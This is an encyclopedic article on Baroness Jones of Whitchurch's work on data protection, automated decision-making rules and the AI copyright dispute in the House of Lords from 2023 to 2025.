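# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch on AI and data policy in the House of Lords

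## From trade union official to Labour's digital spokesperson, to July 2024

Margaret Beryl Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, usually known as Maggie Jones, is a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. She spoke there for Labour on science and technology from October 2023 until the general election of July 2024, and pressed the Conservative government to protect people's data more firmly. She then spent fourteen months as a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI, data and online safety policy. As a minister, she had to defend her own party's data bill.

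### A union career and a lost seat

Jones was born in Cardiff in 1955 and studied sociology at the University of Sussex. In 1979 she became a regional official of the National Union of Public Employees (NUPE), which later merged into UNISON, the public services union. According to the government's biography, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, she was UNISON's director of policy and public affairs from 1994 to 2006. From 1993 to 2005 she also sat on Labour's National Executive Committee, the party's governing body, which she chaired in 2000 and 2001.

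She stood for the House of Commons once, in 2005, as Labour's candidate in Blaenau Gwent, the party's safest seat in Wales. The national party had imposed a women-only shortlist on the local party, and eight of the twelve members of the local executive resigned in protest. Peter Law, who represented the area in the Welsh Assembly, left Labour, stood against her as an independent and won by 9,121 votes. Labour nominated her for a life peerage the following year, and the Labour MP Paul Flynn complained that the Lords should not reward a candidate whom voters had so clearly rejected.

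In opposition after 2010, she spoke for Labour in the Lords on culture, then education, then the environment. She took on the technology brief on 27 October 2023, according to UK Parliament's record of her posts, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*, and held it for a little over eight months before the July 2024 election.

### How the Lords makes law

A bill has a formal first reading and then a second reading, at which peers debate its principles. They examine it line by line at committee stage and can try again to amend it at report stage, when most votes take place. Third reading is largely for tidying up. Some bills go through committee in a side room, as a Grand Committee, where peers cannot vote and a single objection is enough to stop an amendment. The mover therefore explains the amendment, hears the minister's reply, withdraws the amendment and decides whether to bring it back at report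 stage. A peer who withdraws an amendment there has not necessarily changed her mind.

In May 2024, the Commons and the Lords were sending a bill back and forth to agree on a single text, a stage Parliament calls ping-pong. The bill would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over the largest technology companies. In Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, part of the official record of debates, Jones complains that the companies had lobbied to weaken the original text, and offers a compromise. Under it, a company could appeal against the size of a penalty, but could not use the appeal to reopen the regulator's finding that it had broken the rules. The minister thought the courts would see the difference anyway, but Jones called a vote.

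In ping-pong, the Commons can reject a Lords amendment on the ground of financial privilege, its claim to the final say on spending and taxation. It need give no other reason, and by convention the Lords does not then send back the same amendment, though peers may offer a different one.

A private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer introduces independently of the government, goes through the same stages. It rarely becomes law unless ministers support it, because they control most of the Commons timetable.

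Collective responsibility is the most important context for Jones's speeches. Ministers must defend the government's agreed position in public or resign, and the opposition front bench follows a looser version of the same rule. When Jones says "we" from the front bench, she is giving Labour's position, so her speeches there don't show whether she personally agreed with all of it.

### The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill

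Her main work in opposition was on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), which the Conservative government hoped would cut the cost of complying with the UK GDPR, the main UK law on the use of personal data. Ministers had introduced an earlier version in July 2022, paused it when Liz Truss became Conservative leader, and withdrawn and replaced it in March 2023, as Saunders recounts in *The Lords get their teeth into the DPDI Bill*.

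Jones was ill and missed the second reading on 19 December 2023, so Lord Knight opened for Labour in her place, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account of the day by the campaign group Connected by Data. By 3 January 2024 she had tabled a long list of amendments for Grand Committee, on subjects from cookies to the registration of deaths. UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* lists them with a short explanation of each. Several concerned decisions that computers make about people, including one that would extend the Bill's safeguards to partly automated decisions.

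On children's data she mostly followed Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer who has campaigned for years on children's rights online. Jones's name appears beneath Kidron's on a series of amendments in a later list, which UK Parliament published under the same title. One would have required organisations to work out when a user was, or might be, a child. Another would have put children's data in the same protected class as data about health or religion. Others would have excluded children from the Bill's looser rules on reusing data for research, and from a passage naming direct marketing as something a company might do without consent on the basis of its own "legitimate interests".

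The argument was that the Data Protection Act 2018 gave children a higher standard of protection, and that the Bill lowered the general standard in several places without clearly exempting them. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister at DSIT, had assured the committee on 20 March that the intention was at least to maintain children's protection. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) records Kidron reading this promise back to him five days later. Jones wanted the commitment written into the Bill. She advised Camrose to give in and write his own amendment, since the point would otherwise come up at every clause. He replied that the marketing amendment was unnecessary because a company relying on legitimate interests already had to weigh the age of the person concerned.

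She made a longer speech on educational technology, the software that schools use to teach and assess pupils. Kidron's amendment, which Jones had signed, would have required the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to write a code of practice for the companies that sell this software. Jones argued that pupils cannot refuse the software their school has chosen, and that nobody outside the companies could tell what they collected. She also worried that profiles built from school records might settle too early what a child was thought to be good at. Camrose pointed to the regulator's existing guidance and to the Department for Education's work on tougher contracts. He added that the law already let ministers ask for such a code if the evidence warranted one.

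Jones took more of a lead on subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. An organisation could refuse only if the request was "manifestly unfounded" or excessive. Clause 9 changed the test to "vexatious or excessive" and let the organisation take its own resources into account. One of Jones's amendments would have removed the reference to resources, and another would have required an organisation to produce evidence when it refused a request as vexatious. Hansard records her argument that a busy office might find any request vexatious, and that people need this right before they can use most of their others, especially when AI systems handle their data in ways they cannot see. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on data policy, backed the amendments to this clause.

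As she summed it up, the minister had answered that the regulator would issue guidance, that controllers (the organisations holding the data) could consider their resources, and that the saving was about 1%. She called the allowance for resources "the ultimate get-out clause" and asked why the government was bothering if the saving was so small. It was a good question, though a change that hardly reduces the number of requests may also do the public little harm. At a later sitting she asked Camrose to clarify whether the true figure was 50%, as the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had suggested.

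Clause 16 abolished the requirement for foreign companies that handle the data of people in Britain to appoint a representative in the country, whom those people and the regulator can contact. Jones opposed the whole clause. She argued that people would have to pursue companies abroad, in other languages. She said the government had not consulted on the change, and that other countries were adding such a requirement to their laws. She also feared for Britain's "adequacy" status, the European Union's finding that UK law protects data well enough for it to flow freely from Europe.

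Camrose said that companies would still have to be reachable, by whatever means suited them. Jones asked whether the contact could be someone who spoke a different language. He replied that a contact who did not speak English, or was not available at reasonable hours, would break the requirement. On the minister's reading of the Bill, that dealt with the language problem, but it left people with no one in the country to go to.

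Clause 114 would have let ministers relax the rules on direct marketing for "democratic engagement", including messages from political parties. Jones moved to delete it, pointing out that an election was close and that most respondents to the government's consultation had wanted the rules left alone. Camrose said that a future government might want the power, and she told him there was "something slightly seedy about all this".

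The other was Kidron's plan for "data communities", bodies to which people could assign their data rights to be used collectively. Jones seemed keen on the idea, which probably appealed to her as a former union official. She took up Kidron's example of Uber drivers, whose union had helped them get access to their data, and added that a single group request might save companies from handling many separate ones. Camrose answered that people could already appoint non-profit bodies to exercise certain rights for them, and that the market for such intermediaries was too new to interfere with.

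She supported parts of the DPDI Bill. She welcomed a board and chief executive for the regulator, and disagreed with Clement-Jones when he wanted to remove a clause that sent people with a complaint to the company first. Camrose accepted none of the amendments described here. He gave peers letters, offers of meetings and promises to think again before report stage. Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, and the Bill fell when Parliament closed two days later, before reaching that stage.

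### Her remarks on AI in opposition

In these debates, Jones addressed AI regulation only in short questions to ministers and in passages of speeches about data. The first of these remarks came on 24 October 2023, three days before her post officially began and a week before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. She asked why ministers reportedly wanted voluntary guidelines from the big technology companies instead of firmer regulation. In Hansard's *Tuesday 24th October 2023* (2023), Camrose replied that the voluntary agreement was an American one and that someone would need to codify it "to make it non-voluntary", which was an odd answer from a government that was resisting legislation.

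In Grand Committee the following March she backed two amendments of Kidron's on web scraping, the automatic copying of text, pictures and personal data from the internet to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Hansard, Jones said the practice made "a mockery of our existing data rights" and should have been much nearer the centre of the Bill. She said the amendments raised the question of whether prior permission should be required unless people had an easy way to opt out, and asked whether the minister thought existing law was enough. Camrose thought the Bill's rules on risk assessment already covered the point. He cited draft guidance from the regulator under which a developer could lawfully train on scraped personal data if it had a legitimate interest in doing so, needed the data for that purpose and could show that the individual's interests did not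 override its own.

Jones came closest to setting out a policy for the most powerful AI models during a debate on images of child sexual abuse. Kidron had proposed new offences aimed at people who develop or hold AI models and files for making such images. Jones supported her, said that Labour was working on a ban on "nudification" tools, and added that part of the answer was to require transparency and safety reports from everyone at the forefront of AI development. She wrongly told the committee that creating such images with AI was not an offence, and Camrose replied that the law on "pseudo-photographs" already covered them. Kidron's stronger argument was about the models themselves, but Camrose objected that her wording would also catch developers whose legitimate models criminals had misused, and individual users who held lawful files with no criminal intent.

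On 8 May she asked what the government was doing to stop political deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) from undermining the election, and urged it to use the DPDI Bill to close the gap. Camrose listed existing offences. The next day she raised AI and copyright. She contrasted the singer Randy Travis, who had released a song after a stroke using an AI version of his voice with his consent, with the artists whose style AI tools were copying without permission. She asked how the government was involving musicians, artists and writers in deciding how to protect their work. Camrose said it was talking to them, and warned that strict rules in one country would only send the work elsewhere.

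### Labour and the Holmes Bill

The House's most direct debates on AI law in those months were on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond had introduced in November 2023. Jones held the technology brief throughout the bill's passage through the Lords but did not speak on it.

Holmes went through his bill's nine clauses at second reading on 22 March 2024 (Hansard, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). Clause 1 would create an AI authority to look for gaps between the existing regulators, rather than to act as a giant regulator itself. His example was a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system, with nowhere to complain. Clause 2 would put into law a set of principles, many of which the government had published in a White Paper a year earlier. Clause 3 dealt with sandboxes, in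 which companies try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision.

Clause 4 would require organisations to have a responsible officer for AI, though in a small company this could be part of someone's job. Clause 5 would require a label on any product or service that used AI, and a report to the authority on any third-party data or intellectual property involved. Holmes wanted AI companies to use creative work only with consent and for payment. He thought Clause 6, on consulting the public, was probably the most important. The last three clauses covered definitions, a power to create offences and fines, and the Bill's application to the whole United Kingdom.

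Baroness Twycross replied for Labour in place of Lord Leong, who was away, and acknowledged that much of the speech was his. "Self-regulation is simply not enough," she said. A Labour government would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and would set up a regulatory innovation office. She was blunter on copyright than Jones ever was from the opposition benches, saying that developers must seek permission, credit and pay the creators, and be open about what they trained on. Labour supported the principles behind the Bill but remained "open-minded" on the solution.

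Leong spoke again at third reading on 10 May, when he promised that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation", according to Hansard. As before, he welcomed the Bill's principles and left open the purpose, form and extent of any law.

Twycross and Leong made real promises, but neither promised to enact what Holmes had drafted or to create his authority. Twycross regretted that the White Paper proposed no AI regulator. The regulatory innovation office she described would set targets for how quickly regulators gave approvals and compare them with regulators abroad, which is a different job from looking for people whom no regulator protects. Because Twycross and Leong both spoke for the front bench, their promises also bound Jones.

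Camrose argued for waiting before legislating on AI. He said existing regulators could apply the White Paper's principles at once, each in its own field, with a small unit inside DSIT to co-ordinate them and more than £100 million for regulators' skills and for research. He warned that a law written too early might miss the real risks, burden harmless uses or go out of date. He also said that labelling technology did not yet work reliably at scale, and that it was too soon to require even the makers of the most capable systems to have responsible officers. But he conceded that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, and he expected to put regulators under a legal duty to have regard to the principles after a trial period.

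That concession narrowed the argument to timing. Holmes had asked what more ministers would know in twelve months. Camrose answered that they would have a fuller picture of the risks in each sector, but that work has no natural end, because the technology keeps changing while the government studies it. His objections to particular clauses were stronger, such as that a duty to label everything is not much use if the labels do not work.

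The Lords passed the Bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons. Sunak called the election twelve days later, and both the Bill and the DPDI Bill fell. Labour won on 4 July, and on 9 July Jones became a minister at DSIT, at the rank Camrose had held.

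## The Data Bill and decisions made by computer, 2024 to 2026

On 30 July 2024, three weeks after she became a minister, Jones answered a question about AI and jobs from Lord Hannett, a fellow Labour peer. She told him that people had been "sacked by a computer, sometimes incorrectly", and that the government wanted to make sure this was "not possible in future". According to Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes Hansard, she hoped the coming data bill would address some of these issues. That bill became the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the Data Bill). It would let people complain to a human, but it would also let organisations leave many more decisions to software.

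### What the Data Bill kept and dropped

Jones opened the second reading on 19 November 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), she says the Bill aims to grow the economy, modernise digital government and improve people's lives, and forecasts benefits of £10 billion over ten years. The Conservatives had forecast £10.6 billion for the DPDI Bill, which fell with the election, so Labour's changes lowered the forecast by only £0.6 billion. Most of the forecast benefit seems to have had little to do with privacy law. Jones expected digital identity checks to bring in £4.3 billion over a decade, and a national map of underground pipes and cables more than £400 million a year. If those figures belong in the same total, they make up more than four-fifths of it.

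The Bill had eight parts. Part 1 let ministers set up "smart data" schemes, which let customers have a company pass their information to another firm, as open banking already does. Part 2 created a register and trust mark for digital identity providers, Part 3 put the map of pipes and cables on a legal footing, and Part 4 allowed digital registers of births and deaths. Part 5 covered data protection. Part 6 turned the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, into an information commission. Part 7 included NHS computer standards, access to platforms' data for researchers studying online harm, and the preservation of a dead child's online data for coroners. Part 8 contained the usual final provisions.

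Much of the Data Bill came from the DPDI Bill, and Jones paid tribute to Camrose for his work on it. She had revisited Part 5 most thoroughly. Labour dropped the measures that would have weakened organisations' internal checks on how they use data, the "vexatious" test for subject access requests, and the looser marketing rules for political parties. Jones had fought the test and the marketing rules while in opposition. When Camrose tried in committee to change the threshold for access requests, she refused, saying it would undermine people's rights.

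She was less accommodating about scientific research, for which the law lets organisations reuse personal data more freely. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, feared that AI companies would call their work research and mine people's data without consent. Jones replied that the Bill's definition was no wider than existing law, and that a new test of whether the work could reasonably count as scientific narrowed it. Peers added a requirement that the research be in the public interest. The Commons removed it, and on 12 May 2025 Jones asked the Lords to accept the removal.

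### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

Article 22 of the UK GDPR covered decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a computer made alone and that had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation could automate such a decision only if a contract with the person made it necessary, a law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. Even then, the person could put their own case, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

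The Data Bill replaced this with four articles. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps a prohibition for decisions that draw on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these decisions only with the person's explicit consent, or for a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest. The Bill removes the prohibition for all other decisions. Organisations still need a lawful basis for using the data, but they no longer need special permission to automate the decision.

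Under Article 22C, the organisation must in return tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect, and to add to the safeguards. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

Jones argued for the change because organisations did not know when they could automate a decision or which safeguards applied, and some included a person in the process only as a formality. This is a good reason to write "meaningful" into the law, but a weaker one for lifting the general prohibition, since a strict rule could have been just as clear. Adding the word may also have changed little. Lord Vallance, the science minister, who took over these clauses at report stage on 21 January 2025, told peers that it did not change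 the ICO's existing definition, which requires someone to actively review the decision and be free to alter it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Campaigners focused on the loss of the prohibition. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* warned that the clause removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. The charity had made much the same complaint about the Conservative version of the Bill. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, went further, saying in Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* that the Bill was "rolling back the right to human review". That was an overstatement, because Article 22C still gives human review to anyone who asks for it after the decision.

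In the same article, Lord Holmes asks how people could assert their rights if they did not know that a computer had been involved. Jones said the organisation must first tell them and then give them the chance to challenge the decision.

### A worker dismissed by software

Suppose a delivery company uses software to score its drivers on speed and customer ratings. The software dismisses any employee whose score falls below a set level, and no manager looks at the case.

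Under the old Article 22, the dismissal would probably have broken data protection law even if the score was accurate. A dismissal is a significant decision, and no law authorises a computer to make it. An employee can hardly give free consent to it, and the company would struggle to show that the contract required automation when a manager could have decided instead.

Under the new articles the company may let the software decide, provided that it has a lawful basis for using the driver's data and treats him fairly. It must tell him, hear what he has to say, and have someone with the power to reverse the decision look at it if he asks. Some details would change the answer:

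- If the score took account of his health records, Article 22B would apply and the company would be back to needing special grounds.
- If a manager clicked "approve" without looking, the law would still treat the decision as solely automated.
- If a manager really did weigh up the score and agreed with it, the driver would have none of the Article 22C safeguards.

Employment law, including the law on unfair dismissal, applies in every version.

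A computer can therefore still sack someone, which Jones had said in July she wanted to prevent. A human reviews the driver's case only after he has lost his wages, and only if he starts the challenge himself. Clement-Jones had made this objection to the Conservative version in March 2024. According to Hansard, he complained that the safeguards put the burden on the individual, and that British employers would be able to do what employers in the EU could not.

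Jones replied in committee on 16 December 2024 that employment law suited the problem better, because data protection law sets general rules for every setting. She promised that the government would return to it through the Employment Rights Bill and its wider plans for work. Her argument has some merit, but she had taken a different view nine months earlier. Her Amendment 59 to the DPDI Bill would have required ministers to consider ten principles for technology at work whenever they made regulations on automated decisions. The list, which UK Parliament published, included a right to a written explanation and consultation with workers' representatives before an employer brought in a system that might significantly affect them. She called the principles "timeless". Camrose told her that employment law and other existing rules gave enough protection.

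### Her own amendments come back

Several amendments that Jones refused that December closely resembled ones she had tabled in opposition. In March 2024 she had wanted the law to require human reviewers to have competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an understanding of the data. Clement-Jones and Lord Knight now proposed their own competence test. Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrong outcome, but thought the word "meaningful" and the ICO's guidance already covered this.

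Clement-Jones asked whether ministers would define "meaningful" by regulation. Baroness Jones said first that the concept was already in the Bill, then that it was best settled case by case, with help from ICO guidance and ministers' powers to describe particular cases. He called this "slightly splitting hairs". His criticism was fair, since the Bill relied on the word without defining it.

The same gap weakened her answer on partly automated decisions. In opposition she had presented her principles for technology at work as covering automated decision-making "solely or partly in operation", according to Hansard. In the Open Rights Group briefing *Data Use and Access Bill*, delli Santi (2024) urged peers to extend Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. Jones now replied that a predominantly automated decision would already include meaningful human involvement and so did not need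 the safeguards. Camrose agreed with her that a yes-or-no test was clearer. But a tired official who follows the computer's recommendation nearly every time is involved in some sense, and people would dispute whether that involvement is meaningful. Clement-Jones contested her assumption for this reason at report stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

She had also tabled a ban on automated decisions that breached the Equality Act. When Clement-Jones and Knight proposed it again, she replied that organisations already had to obey the Act. He wanted compulsory checks for bias, and pointed out that a decision based on someone's postcode, nationality or sex would fall outside the stricter rules for sensitive data.

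Jones had once proposed that people should receive personalised explanations of decisions made by computer. As a minister she relied on the existing duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Holmes asked whether the notice people would get was the same as a personalised response. She thought so, because each person would receive their own notice and would not have to find it on a website. That notice could still leave out the reasons for the decision. Lord Lucas, a Conservative, said he had studied the clause and could not find the safeguards she described. He asked her to take him through it using a job application as an example, and she agreed to write.

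Her clearest success was in limiting ministers' powers. The DPDI Bill would have let ministers change the safeguards by "adding or varying" them. Jones followed the Lords committee that examines such powers in arguing that varying a safeguard could mean weakening it, and she tabled Amendments 58 and 73 to rule that out. The Act does most of what she wanted. Ministers can add to the Article 22C safeguards, for example by setting a deadline for human review, but they cannot use that power to amend the article itself.

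Ministers can still exempt a type of decision from the safeguards by declaring in regulations that it has no significant effect or that it has enough human involvement. Clement-Jones had warned of this in March 2024, using the algorithm that graded A-levels during the pandemic as his example. Jones assured the committee that ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner, act rationally and win a vote in both Houses. In opposition she had said that such votes were not enough, because Parliament's scrutiny of regulations was so limited.

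Kidron's main concern was children. In the March debate she had insisted that a safeguard is not a right, and that "having regard" to children's interests guarantees them nothing. Jones agreed and signed her amendment to stop ministers from lowering the protection of children's data. In office, Jones defended regulations under which ministers could take children's needs into account, which is a version of "having regard". She rejected Kidron's proposal that every organisation using data should have a duty to recognise children's right to higher protection. She said the duty would burden small charities and raise the question of why other vulnerable people did not get the same. At report stage the government partly conceded, amending the regulator's duties and one of the ministers' powers to state expressly that children merit specific protection.

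Kidron also wanted a code of practice on children's data and AI. Jones answered that ministers could already order one and that the Bill did not need to require it. She said much the same about a code for educational technology, which she had supported in opposition but now thought premature. Clement-Jones said in committee, "I still get Viscount Camrose vibes coming from the Minister." Camrose had earlier given Jones almost the same reply.

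Camrose had changed position as well, and now wanted the principles from his own AI White Paper written into law. He lost the vote by 112 to 79. Some of this is normal when parties move between government and opposition. Jones was bound by the government's collective position, and she had inherited officials who had spent years on the earlier bill. But it is hard to find new evidence in her replies to explain why a safeguard she thought necessary in March was unnecessary by December.

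### Algorithms in the public sector

Three days before the committee debate on automated decisions, Jones also answered for the government on a private member's bill from Clement-Jones. The bill would have required public authorities to assess an algorithm's impact and publish a record of the algorithm before using it. It would also have required them to tell people when a system had wholly or partly made a decision about them, and to explain the decision. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) records her expressing "reservations".

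She relied on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies publish how and why they use an algorithm and what risks they have found. In opposition she had signed an amendment to make using the standard a legal duty. Now she argued that government policy already made it compulsory for departments, and that keeping it out of legislation made it easier to test and improve. Departments also had to promise to publish a record before they could get money for a relevant tool. In a letter to Camrose, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (Jones, 2025), she reported that the government had published 14 new records on 17 December.

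Baroness Freeman, a crossbencher who had worked on such systems, read the records. The record for a tool that finds exporters named the testing method but gave no results, and directed readers to a web page she could not access. The record for a trial of object-detection software in Cambridgeshire gave only the supplier's figure of 43.5% average precision in a test environment. Vallance accepted that the records were not yet as the government would wish. Her findings were better evidence for a legal duty than anything in the December debate, because they showed that documents produced under the policy did not tell the public whether the tools worked. Clement-Jones's bill had reached the Commons but had not become law by September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*.

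### The promised code and the new law

Vallance made the largest concession on automated decisions at report stage, five weeks after Jones had told Kidron that the Bill did not need to require a code. He said that once the Bill became law, an early priority for the government would be to make regulations requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, including guidance on protecting children. Clement-Jones thought the clause on automated decisions was probably the weakest part of the Bill and had tabled an amendment to delete it. He said the code would go a considerable way towards repairing the clause, and withdrew his amendment.

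The dispute over copyright held up the Bill until June 2025, and it became law on 19 June. The new articles on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, five months after Jones had left the government. They leave the meaning of "meaningful human involvement" to the ICO, to any regulations that ministers make, and to the courts if, for example, a dismissed worker brings a case.

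## The dispute with Baroness Kidron over AI and copyright, December 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Jones told peers that an AI developer who copied protected work needed a licence from its owner "unless a specific copyright exception applies". The Earl of Devon, a crossbencher and intellectual property lawyer, read her answer back to the House on 28 January 2025, according to Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025). By then the government had proposed a new exception that would often make the licence unnecessary, and Kidron was leading the opposition to it.

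### Why owners want to see the training data

To train a model, a developer downloads a vast number of texts, pictures or recordings and uses them to adjust the model until it predicts well. Downloading a work means copying it, and later steps may make more copies. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs permission unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover some temporary copies and data mining for non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain will usually need licences.

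But the largest developers told the government that they usually train their models in the United States, where they rely on a "fair use" defence that the American courts have yet to settle, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). British law could still apply when a company brings the finished model into the country. The High Court considered this in the picture library Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI. On 4 November 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026), it ruled that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced protected works. There was no evidence that Stability's model did, and the ruling is under appeal.

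In either country, an owner who sues has to show that the developer copied a particular work, and usually only the developer knows what it copied. "What you cannot see you cannot enforce," Kidron told the Lords on 12 May 2025, according to Hansard. She wanted to require developers to disclose which works they had trained on and how they had obtained them.

Ministers and Kidron also disagreed about whether copyright law was clear. In the foreword to the UK Government's consultation paper *Copyright and AI* (2024), ministers called the law's application to AI training "disputed". Kidron said that only the technology companies disputed it. In May 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, largely conceded her point when he told MPs that the law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose".

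### The consultation of December 2024

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options:

- Option 0 would leave the law as it was.
- Option 1 would strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 would create a broad text and data mining exception, allowing developers to train on protected works without permission.
- Option 3 would create the same kind of exception with an opt-out for owners, and would add training transparency.

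The government preferred Option 3, which would have let developers copy a work unless its owner objected. At present they must ask first. Vallance, who answered for the government in January, said the exception would cover only material that someone had lawfully made available, so it would not excuse training on pirated books. He mainly argued that companies were already training models abroad on British work. The strictest copyright law in the world would not stop them, he said, but it would make AI harder to develop in Britain and might keep foreign models out.

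That is a serious argument against relying on copyright alone, but it does not show that an opt-out would work. Clement-Jones said nobody anywhere had built an effective one. Kidron asked how a single artist was supposed to pursue hundreds of companies. She also complained that the government had chosen its preferred option without a proper economic assessment, and said the assessment officials had offered her consisted of eight bullet points. Vallance accepted that more evidence was needed.

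### The clauses Kidron won in January 2025

Kidron tabled her amendments at report stage with the Labour peer Lord Stevenson, Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Lord Freyberg. She explained them in her *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, which she wrote for MPs after the Lords had passed the amendments.

They covered web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites, and general-purpose AI models. Any crawler or model with a link to the UK, such as being sold there, would have to comply with UK copyright law throughout the model's life, wherever the developer had trained it. Operators would have to identify their crawlers, say what each was for, and use separate crawlers for separate purposes, so that a newspaper could appear in search results without supplying training data. Developers would have to disclose the material they had taken, in enough detail for an owner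 to identify individual works.

The Information Commissioner would enforce these duties with fines and orders, and copyright owners could also sue. The Commissioner would have to report on this enforcement, and ministers would have to review technical ways of protecting copyright.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents some of the largest technology firms, warned that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Kidron answered that copyright owners would learn only whether a company had used their own work, and that the company's valuable secrets lay in how it selected and weighted its data. Her answer is persuasive if each owner enquires privately, but less so if a company has to publish a full list that its competitors can read. Freyberg suggested confidential disclosure to creators' representatives, which would avoid much of the problem.

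Kidron pointed out that the Online Safety Act already applied to services based abroad and that the EU's AI Act had a similar rule for models. Kyle later told MPs not to pretend that Britain had a reach it lacked. Britain can still set conditions for products sold to its own public, but it is harder to know whether some companies would withdraw their models rather than meet them.

Vallance, not Jones, replied to the debate, and called it "premature" to legislate before the consultation had finished. The Conservative front bench also wanted to wait. Kidron told the House that she expected to lose, but peers passed the first amendment by 145 votes to 126 and the rest of her clauses went into the Bill.

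### Jones's three objections

The Commons removed the clauses, and the government instead promised an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months. Kidron called these "a couple of toothless reports". When the Bill returned to the Lords, Jones became the minister chiefly responsible for defending the government's position. Her fullest defence came on 2 June 2025, in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

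Jones said that the copyright policy had always been separate from the Bill and that the Bill did not change copyright law. Kidron replied that her amendments did not change copyright law either, but would help owners use the rights they already had. Jones's objection had also become much weaker once the government added its own copyright clauses to the Bill.

Jones had a better case against legislating piecemeal. She wanted to settle transparency together with technical standards, enforcement and payment, and she warned that Parliament had often rushed through laws and then had to replace them. Kidron complained that ministers disliked the drafting of her comprehensive version and then rejected the shorter one because it was not comprehensive. The Conservative peer Baroness Stowell had said in January that the original amendments could work with or without an opt-out. If so, Parliament could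 have required disclosure before choosing between the four options, although it would still have had to decide how much detail to ask for.

Jones's most frequent argument was that the consultation was unfinished. She asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people and organisations who had replied if Parliament settled the outcome before ministers had considered their answers. Kidron said that most of them would be very happy if the government acted at once. The government's analysis later supported her, finding that most responses reflected the views of rights holders and that most respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources. Many had used template letters, so the total is a poor guide to public opinion, but those respondents seem unlikely to have felt cheated by a transparency law. Jones's case was stronger when she said that a government should read the minority's evidence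 before it legislates.

### Four defeats in May and June 2025

Kidron changed her text several times during ping-pong to meet these objections. Her first new version, Amendment 49B, would have required ministers to make transparency regulations within 12 months, so that copyright owners could find out who had taken their work, what they had taken, when and why. It also included specific provisions for small businesses and for AI companies with headquarters in the UK. The government told peers that its proposals would follow the evidence "rather than any preferred option", and that it needed time to analyse the responses. Camrose, who had stood aside in January, now supported Kidron, and the Lords passed the amendment by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May. The Commons rejected it, citing financial privilege.

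On 19 May Kidron returned with Amendment 49D, which accepted that the government's forthcoming report should determine what transparency would look like. Regulations would follow the report and need approval from both Houses. It was Kidron's most conciliatory text and the hardest for the government to answer, because it allowed the consultation to finish. Hansard lists Jones as the minister in charge of the government's motions that day. Peers backed the amendment by 287 votes to 118, according to *AI and copyright*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

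Kyle asked MPs to reject the amendment on 22 May. In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he objected that it would give the technology secretary powers without indicating how to use them, and that his successors might use them quite differently. He preferred a full act of Parliament. His worry about leaving too much to ministers was reasonable, but Kidron had left the details to them because they had objected to those she proposed earlier. Kyle also said he regretted appearing to take sides by naming a preferred option. He had believed an opt-out could bring the two industries together, and now accepted that it could not. He announced expert working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

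The Commons again relied on financial privilege. Privilege did not prevent MPs from accepting the amendment, because the Deputy Speaker had told them she would record a waiver if they did. But in the formal reason they sent back, Reason 49E, they cited only the charge on public funds and none of Kyle's arguments.

Jones asked the Lords to give way on 2 June and offered three commitments. The report would also cover models trained overseas and the enforcement of the rules. The government would publish the report and the impact assessment within nine months instead of 12. If they were not ready after six months, ministers would give Parliament a progress report. She warned that further delay would hold up everything else in the Bill, including help for bereaved parents and new offences on intimate deepfakes.

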